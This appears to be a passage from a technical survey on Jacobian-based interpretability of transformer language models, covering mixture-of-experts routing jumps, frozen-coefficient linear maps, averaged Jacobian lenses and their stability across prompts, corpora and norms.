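$$p_e = \frac{\exp(z_e)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(z_j)}, \qquad o = \sum_{e\in S} p_e E_e(x).$$

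As long as the set $S$ stays the same, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x} = \underbrace{\sum_{e\in S} p_e\,\frac{\partial E_e}{\partial x}}_{\text{expert term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{e\in S} p_e\,(E_e(x) - o)\,w_e^\top}_{\text{router term}}.$$

*Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering* (2026) splits the Jacobian in the same way for a layer that uses all its experts. For top-$k$ selection, *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor $p_e(E_e - o)$ and shows that the scores of unselected experts have no effect while the selection is fixed.

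The two terms resemble the value and pattern terms of attention, with experts in place of tokens. The router term is small when one expert has nearly all the weight or when the selected experts produce similar outputs. It is exactly zero when only one expert is selected, because that expert's weight is always 1. Some models instead apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting, as *ReMoE* (2024) describes. The weight of a single selected expert can then vary, and the scores of unselected experts affect it.

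In many mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, each expert is itself a gated feed-forward network with its own $W_g$, $W_u$ and $W_d$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates gate effects from value effects in ordinary models, but not in MoE layers. Two inputs to an MoE layer may go to different experts, in which case they share no gates or values to compare.

The Jacobian can also jump at a selection boundary. If two prompts produce similar activations on opposite sides of the boundary, the expert terms in their Jacobians contain different weight matrices. In an ordinary gated layer, two activations that are close enough always have similar Jacobians.

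### The jump when the selection changes

*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training system, gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another, because the two runs round numbers differently. To see how such a switch affects the output, suppose experts 2, 7 and 8 have scores of 3, 1.01 and 1.00 and outputs of 1, 5 and −5. The layer selects experts 2 and 7 and produces 1.48.

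Suppose a small change lowers the score of expert 7 by 0.02. The derivative predicts that the output falls by 0.008. But expert 8 replaces expert 7, so the output falls by 1.20, to 0.28.

At the boundary where one expert replaces another, their scores are tied, so either would receive the same weight $p$. Crossing the boundary therefore changes the output by $p(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$, however small the step. The expert that leaves has the lowest weight of the $k$ selected, so $p$ is at most $1/k$. Models that use more experts per token thus tend to have smaller jumps, but they also have more possible swaps. There are 12 when two of eight experts are selected and 1,984 when eight of 256 are.

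A derivative describes the limit of ever smaller changes, so it omits the jump in a layer's output when the router selects different experts. Unless the activation lies exactly on a boundary between selections, a small enough change leaves the selection as it is. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that top-$k$ routing divides the input space into regions in which the layer is smooth, separated by boundaries that have no volume. Backpropagation returns the derivative for the current region. The averaged Jacobian therefore omits the jumps too, however many prompts it is averaged over.

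Activations can be close to routing boundaries even if the boundaries have no volume. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that most of the space near a boundary is near a swap of just two experts. They also model a series of small random changes to the input. Once the input's typical movement towards the nearest boundary equals its starting distance from it, the chance of having crossed a boundary is at least 32 percent.

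An experiment on a small image model with 32 experts per layer, four of them active, demonstrated the jump. As the change across a boundary became smaller, the difference in the output did not shrink towards zero. The point was chosen because it had a large jump, so the experiment confirms that jumps exist but doesn't show how large they usually are.

Reinforcement learning provides evidence that language models often operate near these boundaries. One program generates text and another uses it to update the model. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), small numerical differences between the two programs can send a token to a different expert and change the scores of the output tokens. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) addresses this by recording the experts used during generation and reusing them in training. Interventions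 with lens vectors are usually much larger than rounding errors, so they probably change the selected experts for many tokens. A change of expert in one layer also alters the input to later routers, which can cause them to select different experts too.

Other routing methods avoid the jump. *ReMoE* replaces top-$k$ selection with a function that lowers an expert's weight to zero before the expert drops out. This makes the output continuous, although its slope can still change abruptly at that point. Tran Huu and colleagues keep top-$k$ routing but gradually mix in experts whose scores are just below the threshold. On the WikiText-103 language benchmark, their method reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4, but used an average of 0.5 more experts per token.

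### What researchers have measured in mixture-of-experts models

The effect of routing on the Jacobian depends on how much the experts differ. *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) averaged each expert's Jacobian over text and compared the averages within a layer using cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 would mean that two experts respond to input changes in the same way on average, apart from overall size.

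| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, first dataset | 0.085 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, second dataset | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, first dataset | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, second dataset | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The experts' average responses therefore have almost nothing in common, but their inputs are less distinct. For each expert, Liu found the five directions in which its inputs vary most, then measured the angles between these sets of directions. In the middle layer of Mixtral, the typical angle was about 64 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. So different experts can apply nearly unrelated transformations to partly similar activations.

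These figures leave out the router term, the attention layers and the identity. The complete local Jacobians for two prompts can be much more alike than the experts those prompts use, because the prompts share the rest of the model.

If experts have dissimilar Jacobians, the average expert term can point in a very different direction from the term for a single token. A simplified calculation assumes that a layer uses all its $N$ experts equally often and gives the $k$ selected ones equal weight, and that the experts' Jacobians are constant, equal in size and uncorrelated. The cosine similarity between one token's expert term and the average is then $\sqrt{k/N}$, which is 0.5 for two of eight experts and 0.18 for eight of 256. Real models depart from these assumptions, and some have shared experts that process every token, which makes the Jacobians at different tokens more alike.

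The averages are nevertheless very stable. *Inkling J-space lens* (2026) provides averaged Jacobians for Inkling, a model with about 950 billion parameters and 256 selectable and two shared experts per layer. Two versions, each computed from a separate set of 125 prompts, had a median similarity of 0.997 when compared layer by layer.

This measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the lens vectors for different tokens relate to one another, so rotating the whole set doesn't affect it. Elie Bakouch explains it in *J-space, open models* and reports a CKA of about 0.5 to 0.7 between different trained models at matching depths. The experiments were informal, and an AI agent designed them in part and ran them almost autonomously. Bakouch calls nearly all of the work "vibe coded" and disclaims expertise in the field.

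*Laguna-XS-2.1 J-lens* (2026) compares several changes to a model with about 33 billion parameters, which uses eight of 256 experts per layer. The distance here is 1 minus the CKA:

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, same model | 0.007 |
| Expert weights stored at four-bit precision | 0.008 |
| Earlier version of the model | 0.362 |

Reducing the precision of the experts changed the average Jacobian about as much as using different prompts did. The two models had identical weights outside the experts, including in the router, apart from a tiny difference in the first layer. Less precise experts change the input to later routers, so some tokens may still have gone to different experts, but any such switches barely affected the average.

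Two averages can agree closely even when individual prompts differ from them. In the Inkling comparison, each half of the data had 16,000 tokens. With even routing, each selectable expert would process about 500 of them per layer, enough for both averages to include a similar mixture of experts. A single token uses only eight of these experts per layer. The averages also share the identity and the unembedding, which raises their CKA.

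A model's expert routing is also related to its J-lens readings. In *Beyond the Trace*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined J-lens word directions into 64 broader readings and recorded them while models solved competition mathematics problems. They then predicted the readings from how much the model used each expert in three layers. Across gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median correlation between predicted and actual readings was 0.69 to 0.86 for complete solutions, and 0.42 to 0.48 when predicting from the experts used for a single token. Shuffling the routing data between solutions reduced the correlation to about zero.

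Part of this relationship could come from the words in each solution, since both the choice of experts and the readings depend on the text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed the variation that word counts and length could predict, and routing still explained about 8 percent of what remained in gpt-oss-20b. Routing from another solution to the same problem explained only 1 to 2 percent.

The experiment used a fixed lens and didn't measure local Jacobians, but it suggests that differences in routing are related to the concepts a lens is supposed to find. If a concept appears mainly when certain experts are active, a Jacobian averaged over general text gives those experts too little weight for the prompts in which the concept matters.

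How much the router term contributes to these averages is a separate question. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes a variant, the R-lens, that removes this term in two MoE models by treating the router's weights as constants. A direct test of routing would compare the complete local Jacobians of similar activations when they use the same experts and when they use different ones.

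## If the nonlinear parts are frozen, is the model linear?

Attention weights, gates and normalisation factors all multiply other values in the network. If we freeze these multipliers at their values for one prompt, the rest of the network is linear, and a set of matrices reproduces the output for that prompt exactly. James Golden builds a method on this fact in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the later, published version of the paper on locally linear mappings. The matrices are not the model's derivatives at that prompt, and they generally give wrong outputs for other prompts.

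### One matrix for every token

Golden writes each nonlinear operation as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input itself. The method then holds $A(x)$ constant. In the table, a star marks a value from the prompt:

| Operation | Held constant | Linear map that remains |
|---|---|---|
| RMS normalisation | the root mean square $r$ | $\gamma \odot x / r^*$ |
| SiLU on its own | the factor $\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z^*)\,z$ |
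| Gated feed-forward layer | the whole gate, $\text{SiLU}(W_g x)$ | $W_d\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x^*) \odot W_u x\big)$ |
| Attention head | the attention weights $a_i$ | $\sum_i a_i^*\, W_V x_i$ |

In practice this takes a few changes to the code. The software library PyTorch has an operation, detach, that makes backpropagation treat a number as a constant. As in the frozen-QK lens, the forward pass stays the same. The backward pass gives one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and together they satisfy

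$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*,$$

where $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$ (its vector before the first layer) and $y^*$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The sum has no remainder because the linear layers in these models have no biases, which are constants added to a layer's output.

In double-precision arithmetic, the reconstruction error was less than $10^{-13}$ of the size of the output. The paper shows this for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and for Phi 4, OLMo 2 and others in its appendix. The earlier version by Golden tested models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and found errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision, so the error depends on how the computer rounds numbers.

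The equation holds by algebra, so the tiny error confirms that the code is correct but is not a discovery about language models. Many other matrices are just as exact. For any non-zero input $x$ with output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$, whatever the model did in between. Golden's matrices are informative because they follow the model's own operations.

Even if we follow the model's operations, we still have to choose what to freeze. Suppose a gated neuron has a gate input of 2 and a value of 1, so its output is 1.76. Golden freezes the gate, so the output is 1.76 times the value and the matrix traces it back through $W_u$. We could instead freeze the value and the factor $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The output would then be 0.88 times the gate input, which is also 1.76, but the matrix would trace it back through $W_g$.

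*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a similar ambiguity in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that divide an output among the inputs. When two numbers are multiplied, one LRP rule gives each half the credit. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the credits are 6, 6 and 12 if the first two numbers are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. The function and its derivatives are the same in both cases.

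### Accounting for an output, predicting a change

A frozen coefficient can differ from the derivative. For the SiLU function at an input of −2, the frozen coefficient is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, while the derivative is about −0.09.

| | Frozen coefficient (0.119) | Slope (−0.091) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at −2 | −0.238 | 0.182 | −0.238 |
| Change in output when the input rises by 0.1 | 0.012 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

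Multiplying the input by the frozen coefficient gives the exact output, but using the coefficient to predict how the output changes gives the wrong sign. The derivative predicts that change, but multiplying the input by it gives an output with the wrong sign. On a graph of the function, the frozen coefficient is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point, and the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point.

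For a whole layer, the product rule relates the two. If $y = A(x)\,x$, a small change $\delta$ in the input has the first-order effect

$$J\delta = A(x)\,\delta + \big(\Delta A\big)\,x,$$

where $\Delta A$ is the first-order change in the coefficients caused by $\delta$. Freezing drops the last term. In attention this removes the pattern and query terms. In RMS normalisation it removes the projection, which is what makes an ordinary Jacobian lose the updates when it multiplies the activation.

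The two kinds of matrix are the same in some simpler networks. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its frozen coefficient and its slope are either both 1 or both 0. In a network made only of ReLU neurons and linear layers without biases, multiplying the input by the ordinary Jacobian gives the output, and the same matrix applies to every input that switches on the same neurons. Such networks are called piecewise linear, and Golden took the idea from work on image-denoising networks of this type. Golden calls transformers "pointwise" linear instead, because their coefficients change continuously and no region shares a single matrix.

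The dropped term can also change the rank of the matrix. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, derives the same split for attention and gives a small example in which the frozen matrix has rank one but the true Jacobian has rank two. A low-rank frozen matrix therefore doesn't show that the Jacobian is low-rank.

### Exact at home, wrong away

The two-dimensional function from the introduction, $y = (a + ab,\; b)$, shows what happens when a frozen map meets another prompt. The second entry gates the first, so freezing the gate gives

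$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1+b^* & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Prompt A has the input $(1, 2)$ and prompt B has $(1, -3)$, so the top-left number is 3 for A and −2 for B.

| Map | Output for prompt A | Output for prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen in prompt A | (3, 2) | (3, −3) |
| Frozen in prompt B | (−2, 2) | (−2, −3) |
| Mean of the two maps | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −3) |
| True output | (3, 2) | (−2, −3) |

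Each map is exact for its own prompt, but for the other prompt it has the wrong sign in the first entry. The mean of the two maps is wrong for both prompts. Checking the reconstruction for prompt A would not reveal these errors, because it tests the matrix only with the gate value that produced it.

Freezing $a$ instead of $b$ gives the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & a^* \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, which is exact for both prompts because $a$ is 1 in both. But for the input $(2, 2)$, the map with the gate frozen in prompt A gives the true output, $(6, 2)$, while the map with $a$ frozen at 1 gives $(4, 2)$. A frozen map transfers between prompts to the extent that the frozen quantities stay the same, and its reconstruction error on the prompt where it was frozen doesn't measure this.

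Golden states that the matrices will be extremely different even a short distance away in embedding space, but does not report the error when a matrix is applied to a nearby input or to another prompt, so the work leaves open how fast they change. In a model without expert routing, the coefficients vary continuously with the input, so sufficiently close inputs must have similar matrices. Golden adds that nearby embeddings may matter little because real inputs come from a finite vocabulary. This is a fair point about embeddings, but it doesn't apply to the middle layers, where interventions can move an activation by any amount.

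### Low rank, and what the steering examples show

Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of directions, one in the input and one in the output, each with a strength called a singular value. Golden summarises the singular values with the stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest. It equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero.

Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The input and output directions often correspond to recognisable words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main input directions in Llama 3.2 3B include "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions include possible next words such as "most" and "first". Maps to the intermediate layers of Qwen 3 14B yield intelligible words only from about layer 25. For 38 of the 100 phrases, Qwen 3's weaker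 directions also contained related words in other languages, mainly Chinese.

Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. The evidence supports this for one token in one prompt at a time. Even then, the smaller singular values can supply much of the output if the embedding is nearly perpendicular to the main input direction. At a stable rank of 1.06, their combined size is about a quarter of the largest singular value.

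The result also does not imply that an averaged matrix has low rank, because the mean of a hundred rank-one matrices with different directions can have rank 100. Ostrow and colleagues make the same point about the singular values and directions of ordinary Jacobians.

Golden also used the matrices to steer text. The procedure computes the frozen maps up to a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", then applies them to the embeddings $x_{\text{new}}$ of an unrelated prompt. It mixes the result with that prompt's own activation $f(x_{\text{new}})$:

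$$f_{\text{steered}} = \lambda\, f(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, J^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}.$$

The paper gives three examples, labeled as pilot results. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, asked to continue a sentence about a trip to Arizona, placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B described the bridge as a Broadway show.

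According to Golden, this success validates that the matrices capture real semantic representations. They do seem to contain the concept of the bridge, but the examples also show that the maps poorly reproduce the model's computation on a new prompt. A map that transferred correctly would have produced the new prompt's own activation, which is about a painting, so mixing it in would have changed nothing. If one pair of input and output directions dominates a matrix, the matrix sends nearly any input along the same output direction. The procedure may therefore amount to adding a fixed "bridge" vector, and testing this would require a comparison with an ordinary steering vector.

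### Frozen coefficients and large changes

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring transfer. It aims for an estimate that takes little compute of the effect of replacing an activation in one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. Its 100 pairs of prompts are sentences in which one person gives an object to another, with the two people swapped in the second version. For every replacement, it compares the actual effect on the scores of the two names with two estimates. One multiplies the difference between the activations by the gradient. The other uses coefficients from relevance propagation, which holds attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function constant, and splits the credit equally in gated layers.

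For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the actual effects, compared with 0.956 for the estimates using frozen coefficients. The paper highlights this contrast, but the frozen coefficients also did better across the other seven models, most clearly for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

This differs from the SiLU example, in which the frozen coefficient got the direction of a change wrong, because the changes differ in size. Raising the input from −2 to 0 changes the output by 0.238, which is exactly what the frozen coefficient predicts, while the derivative at −2 predicts −0.182. The frozen coefficient is the average slope between zero and the current input, so it can be more accurate when an intervention removes or replaces an activation. For a small enough change, the derivative is always more accurate,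 as long as it exists and isn't zero.

The experiment tests transfer only between paired sentences that share a template and differ only in the names, not between arbitrary prompts. Using such similar sentences probably keeps many coefficients similar. A high correlation also shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but not that they are the right size.

You et al. obtained a more mixed result for attention in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They removed one input token at a time and compared the effect with the relevance that two methods assigned to the token. The method that holds the attention weights constant agreed better with the actual effects overall, especially when applied in the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, assigning some relevance to the attention weights could work better. Both methods use their own rules for dividing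 credit, so these results don't compare a frozen map with the exact derivative.

### What a map for each prompt offers, and what it costs

Per-prompt maps divide an actual output exactly among the tokens, which an averaged map cannot do. The score of a word with unembedding row $u$ is the sum of the terms $u^\top J_i^+ x_i^*$, one for each token $i$. The same division works for the output of a single layer or attention head. In an averaged matrix, contributions that point in opposite directions in different prompts cancel, even if each was decisive in its own prompt.

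The frozen map's contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't fully explain it. In the example of the passport in the blue drawer, the frozen map can credit "blue" with the content that the later head copies. It gives the last "passport" no credit for directing the head to that position, because "passport" does this through the query, which affects only the attention weights, and those are frozen. The ordinary Jacobian includes this influence, but its contributions don't add up to the output.

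The frozen map has to be recalculated for every prompt. Golden reports that this takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B. Storage also grows with prompt length. Each matrix in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 rows and columns, so the maps from 1,000 tokens to a single predicted token would take about 38 gigabytes in single precision. An approximate method finds only the matrices' strongest directions, without forming the matrices themselves. On Gemma 3 4B it handled up to 100 tokens with 16 directions each, and the longest test, with one direction per token, exceeded 400 tokens. The J-lens, by contrast, does most of its computation once rather than for every prompt. The variant in *R-lens*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, keeps this advantage by averaging a quantity related to the frozen map.

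Many questions about a single prompt don't require the full Jacobian matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) points out that multiplying a Jacobian by one chosen vector takes a small, constant number of passes, however many dimensions the model has. A researcher can therefore find the first-order effect of one direction in one prompt with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for the full matrix.

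## How much do measured Jacobians differ between contexts?

Local Jacobians from different contexts differ widely in size, and their average does not closely resemble them. But separate samples of similar text give almost the same average, because averaging over enough contexts removes even large individual differences.

### Exact Jacobians from 96 texts

Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians with their mean in four models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They took six texts from each of 16 datasets, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, program code, news, poems, recipes and contract clauses. They cut each text to 57 tokens and computed the exact Jacobian from the middle of the network to the last layer at eight token positions. This gave 768 matrices per model.

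All these Jacobians have a lag of one, so they describe how a change at one position affects the next. Jacobians at lag zero would probably vary less, because they share an identity term that the lag-one Jacobians lack.

The comparison covers two properties. One is the set of singular values, the strengths of a matrix's main directions. Ostrow and colleagues took the logarithms of the 100 largest and plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The other property is the main directions themselves. For any two matrices, they measured the distance between the sets of 100 leading directions as

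$$\sqrt{2\sum_{k=1}^{100}\sin^2\theta_k},$$

where the $\theta_k$ are the angles between the two sets. The distance is 0 for identical sets and 14.1 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for input and output directions, and present the plots as a demonstration that the mean can deviate grossly from the individual Jacobians.

The plots are good evidence that the mean Jacobian is not typical of the individual Jacobians, but they don't reliably show how far apart the matrices are. A two-dimensional projection preserves only part of the distance between lists of 100 numbers. For the singular values, the researchers also fitted the projection to the individual Jacobians alone, so it can hide a difference that separates the mean from all of them. The plots also don't show the typical cosine similarity between Jacobians from two contexts.

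A small example shows how a mean can have singular values unlike those of any member:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\0&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix amplifies one direction four times as much as the other, but their mean amplifies both equally. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that if all the matrices share the same set of singular values, assigned in random order to fixed directions, the singular values of the mean all converge to a single number.

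Averaging can also create selectivity that the individual Jacobians lack. The diagonal matrices with entries $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ both have singular values of 2 and 2, so they amplify every direction equally, but their mean has singular values of 2 and 0. The singular values of an averaged Jacobian therefore don't show how selectively the model responds in any one context.

### Earlier comparisons of single layers

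In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) directly measured the similarity of local Jacobians in more than 30 language models. Each Jacobian covered a single layer's update, without the identity term from the residual connection. To compare two Jacobians, they took the main input and output directions of one and tested whether the other maps each input direction to the matching output direction with the expected strength.

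In trained models, the Jacobians for a token's effect on itself agreed strongly from token to token. For one token's effect on another, agreement varied between token pairs. Untrained models generally showed neither pattern, so training makes these Jacobians more alike. The comparisons used tokens from the same prompt, which share more context than tokens from unrelated texts.

The score is hard to interpret on its own. It equals

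$$c = 1 - \frac{\lVert U'^\top J V' - S\rVert_F}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $U'$ and $V'$ hold the main output and input directions of one Jacobian, $J$ is the other, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of $J$'s largest singular values $s_i$. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the directions don't overlap at all, $U'^\top J V'$ is zero. With ten equal singular values, the score is then still $1 - \sqrt{10}/10 = 0.68$. The contrast with untrained models is therefore more informative than the score itself.

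Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians for every layer of their models, but they gave each layer only the last token's activation, with no other tokens to attend to. The pattern and query terms, an important source of variation, are therefore zero, so any spread between their samples comes from normalisation and the feed-forward layers.

They summarise each matrix by its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. In Llama 3.1 8B this is about a million in the early layers, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and rises to 100,000 or more in the later layers. The condition number measures how unevenly a layer stretches its input, but two Jacobians with the same condition number can act on entirely different directions.

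### A few position pairs dominate

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined the size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B. Their measure, Jacobian energy, is the squared norm

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\rVert^2.$$

Total energy was highest in the early layers and fell with depth. Within a layer, a small fraction of the pairs had most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth.

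Yan and colleagues attribute the fall to the shorter path from late layers to the output. The growth of the residual stream may also contribute, because a change of length 1 is a larger fraction of a short early activation than of a long late one.

To locate the energy, they mapped the 400 strongest pairs in each layer, about 13 percent of the total. In many pairs, the source and target positions were the same or close together, especially in late layers. Others shared a source position where a change affected many later positions, or a target position that responded to changes at many earlier ones.

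Squaring the norms makes the concentration look more extreme. Suppose ten of 100 Jacobians have a norm of 10 and the other 90 have a norm of 1. The ten large ones have 92 percent of the energy but only 53 percent of the summed norms. An average adds the matrices without squaring them, so the norms are a better guide to how much each one can contribute. Two large Jacobians with opposite effects still cancel in the average.

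Yan and colleagues call a position a sparse concept when it has many strong connections, recurs across prompts and falls on an interpretable token. Attention sinks also recur across prompts and affect many later positions, so energy alone can't distinguish a sink from a position that holds a concept. Still, lenses built from the strongest pairs recovered unstated concepts somewhat more often.

The size of the derivative also depends on lag. In informal experiments, Bakouch averaged Jacobians separately for each lag in six models, using 250 prompts per model. At a lag of one, the derivative was at most a quarter of its size at lag zero, and in the deepest layers it was 3 to 6 percent. In 128-token sequences, the derivative in some middle layers seemed to level off at longer lags. This was largely an artefact of the short sequences, in which only early source positions have distant targets.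 With 4,096 tokens, the derivative kept falling, roughly as a power of the lag.

These figures are norms of averages, so the decline could come from weaker individual Jacobians or from more cancellation between them. Maiorca and colleagues measured the norms of individual Jacobians and also found a slow decline, close to a power law, which was slower in larger models. Weaker individual Jacobians therefore probably explain at least part of the decline Bakouch observed.

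### Heavy tails, means and medians

Gurnee and colleagues found that the variation in Jacobians is heavy-tailed, both between positions in a prompt and between prompts. A median is less sensitive to extreme samples than a mean. For example, the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46 have a mean of 10 and a median of 1.

They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including taking the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean. They also considered leaving out the first few positions, positions with unusually long activations, and prompts with unusually large Jacobians. They compared mean and median versions of each recipe with the frozen-QK lens, and the results were fairly consistent.

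The agreement suggests that extreme samples don't determine which words the lens ranks highly, but those samples could still have a large effect on the matrix. The readout test counts a success when the unstated word appears among the top words at any layer, so many of the matrix's entries could change without affecting the score.

The median also lacks the mean's useful property that each token's lens vector is the gradient of the token's average score. A matrix of medians is generally not an average derivative, and the linear map it represents depends on the choice of coordinates.

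### Why the average can be stable when its members are not

Suppose every local Jacobian has norm 1 and consists of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its own. Let $m$ be the squared norm of the shared part. If the specific parts are independent and average to zero, the cosine similarity between two separate averages of $N$ Jacobians is approximately

$$\frac{m}{m + (1-m)/N}.$$

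With $m = 0.05$, only 5 percent of each Jacobian's energy is shared:

| Jacobians in each average | Similarity of the two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 |

The similarity between a single Jacobian and the true mean stays at $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, however many samples we average. Two averages can therefore be nearly identical even when neither is close to any local Jacobian. The two Inkling lenses may agree closely for the same reason.

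Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to compute the J-lens from 1 to 1,000. With only 10, it already performed better than the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction. Adding more prompts improved it modestly. Ten prompts of 128 tokens contain about 83,000 source-target pairs, so even this small corpus gives an average over many contexts. But pairs within a prompt are not independent, which slows the average's convergence, and heavy tails slow it further.

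*JLD* (2026) found similar stability in a lens for an image model. The subspace fitted on ten images had an overlap of 0.877 with the one fitted on 100, where 1 means identical. Targeting the next layer instead of the final one reduced the overlap to 0.510, so the choice of target mattered much more than the sample. This lens averages squared responses, which can't cancel, so its stability is less surprising than that of the J-lens.

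### A different corpus can give a different average

An average can be stable within one kind of text and still differ from the average for another. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, computed Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B from English and Chinese web texts, with 100 texts per lens. They applied the lenses to the same activations from 80 prompts and counted how often the top token differed:

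| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The disagreement between languages is far larger than the variation from resampling texts. Results were similar for Qwen3.5-9B, where the two lenses gave different top tokens for 51 to 80 percent of prompts at the tested layers. Tripling the number of texts barely changed these rates, as we would expect if the two lenses are converging on different averages. English and German lenses also disagreed, so a difference in script does not fully explain the result.

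Some of the disagreement comes from lenses giving the same word in different languages. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. To look for shared meaning, He and colleagues broke the unembedding down into features that several tokens can share. When the two lenses' top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44 percent of cases for Qwen and about 60 percent for Ministral.

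For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the readouts were mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens, even though the activations were the same. The language of a readout can therefore come from the texts used to compute the lens. This weakens an inference by Gurnee and colleagues, who obtained English words from intermediate activations on a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the intermediate computation occurs in English.

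Gurnee and colleagues also tried restricting the kind of text in their corpus, leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, and excluding positions where the next token was punctuation or another non-alphanumeric symbol. None of these changes meaningfully improved the lens. This is consistent with the results for Ministral and Qwen, because two lenses can detect a known concept equally often and still rank different words first on many prompts.

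### The choice of norm

All comparisons of Jacobians depend on how one measures a change in the later vector. The usual measure, Euclidean length, treats every entry as equally important, even though the learned scales in the model's final normalisation give some entries more weight than others.

Suppose the final vector has two entries, with scales of 1/30 and 1. The same small change at an earlier layer shifts the final vector by $(30, 1)$ in prompt A and by $(30, -1)$ in prompt B:

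| Measured | Prompt A | Prompt B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scale | (30, 1) | (30, −1) | 0.998 |
| After the scale | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

The responses in the two contexts seem almost identical before the scale is applied, but are perpendicular afterward. With different numbers, the scale could just as well make dissimilar responses look alike.

In Gemma-4-31B, the scales shrink some directions roughly 30 times more than others. When influence is measured by the length of the final vector before scaling, a few directions appear to account for nearly all of a layer's influence, but steering the model along them has little effect on its output. Applying the scale before measuring the length removes this apparent dominance, and leaving out just the eight most extreme entries has much the same effect. Omitting the scale also changes which layers seem similar, distorting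 the usual division into early, middle and late groups.

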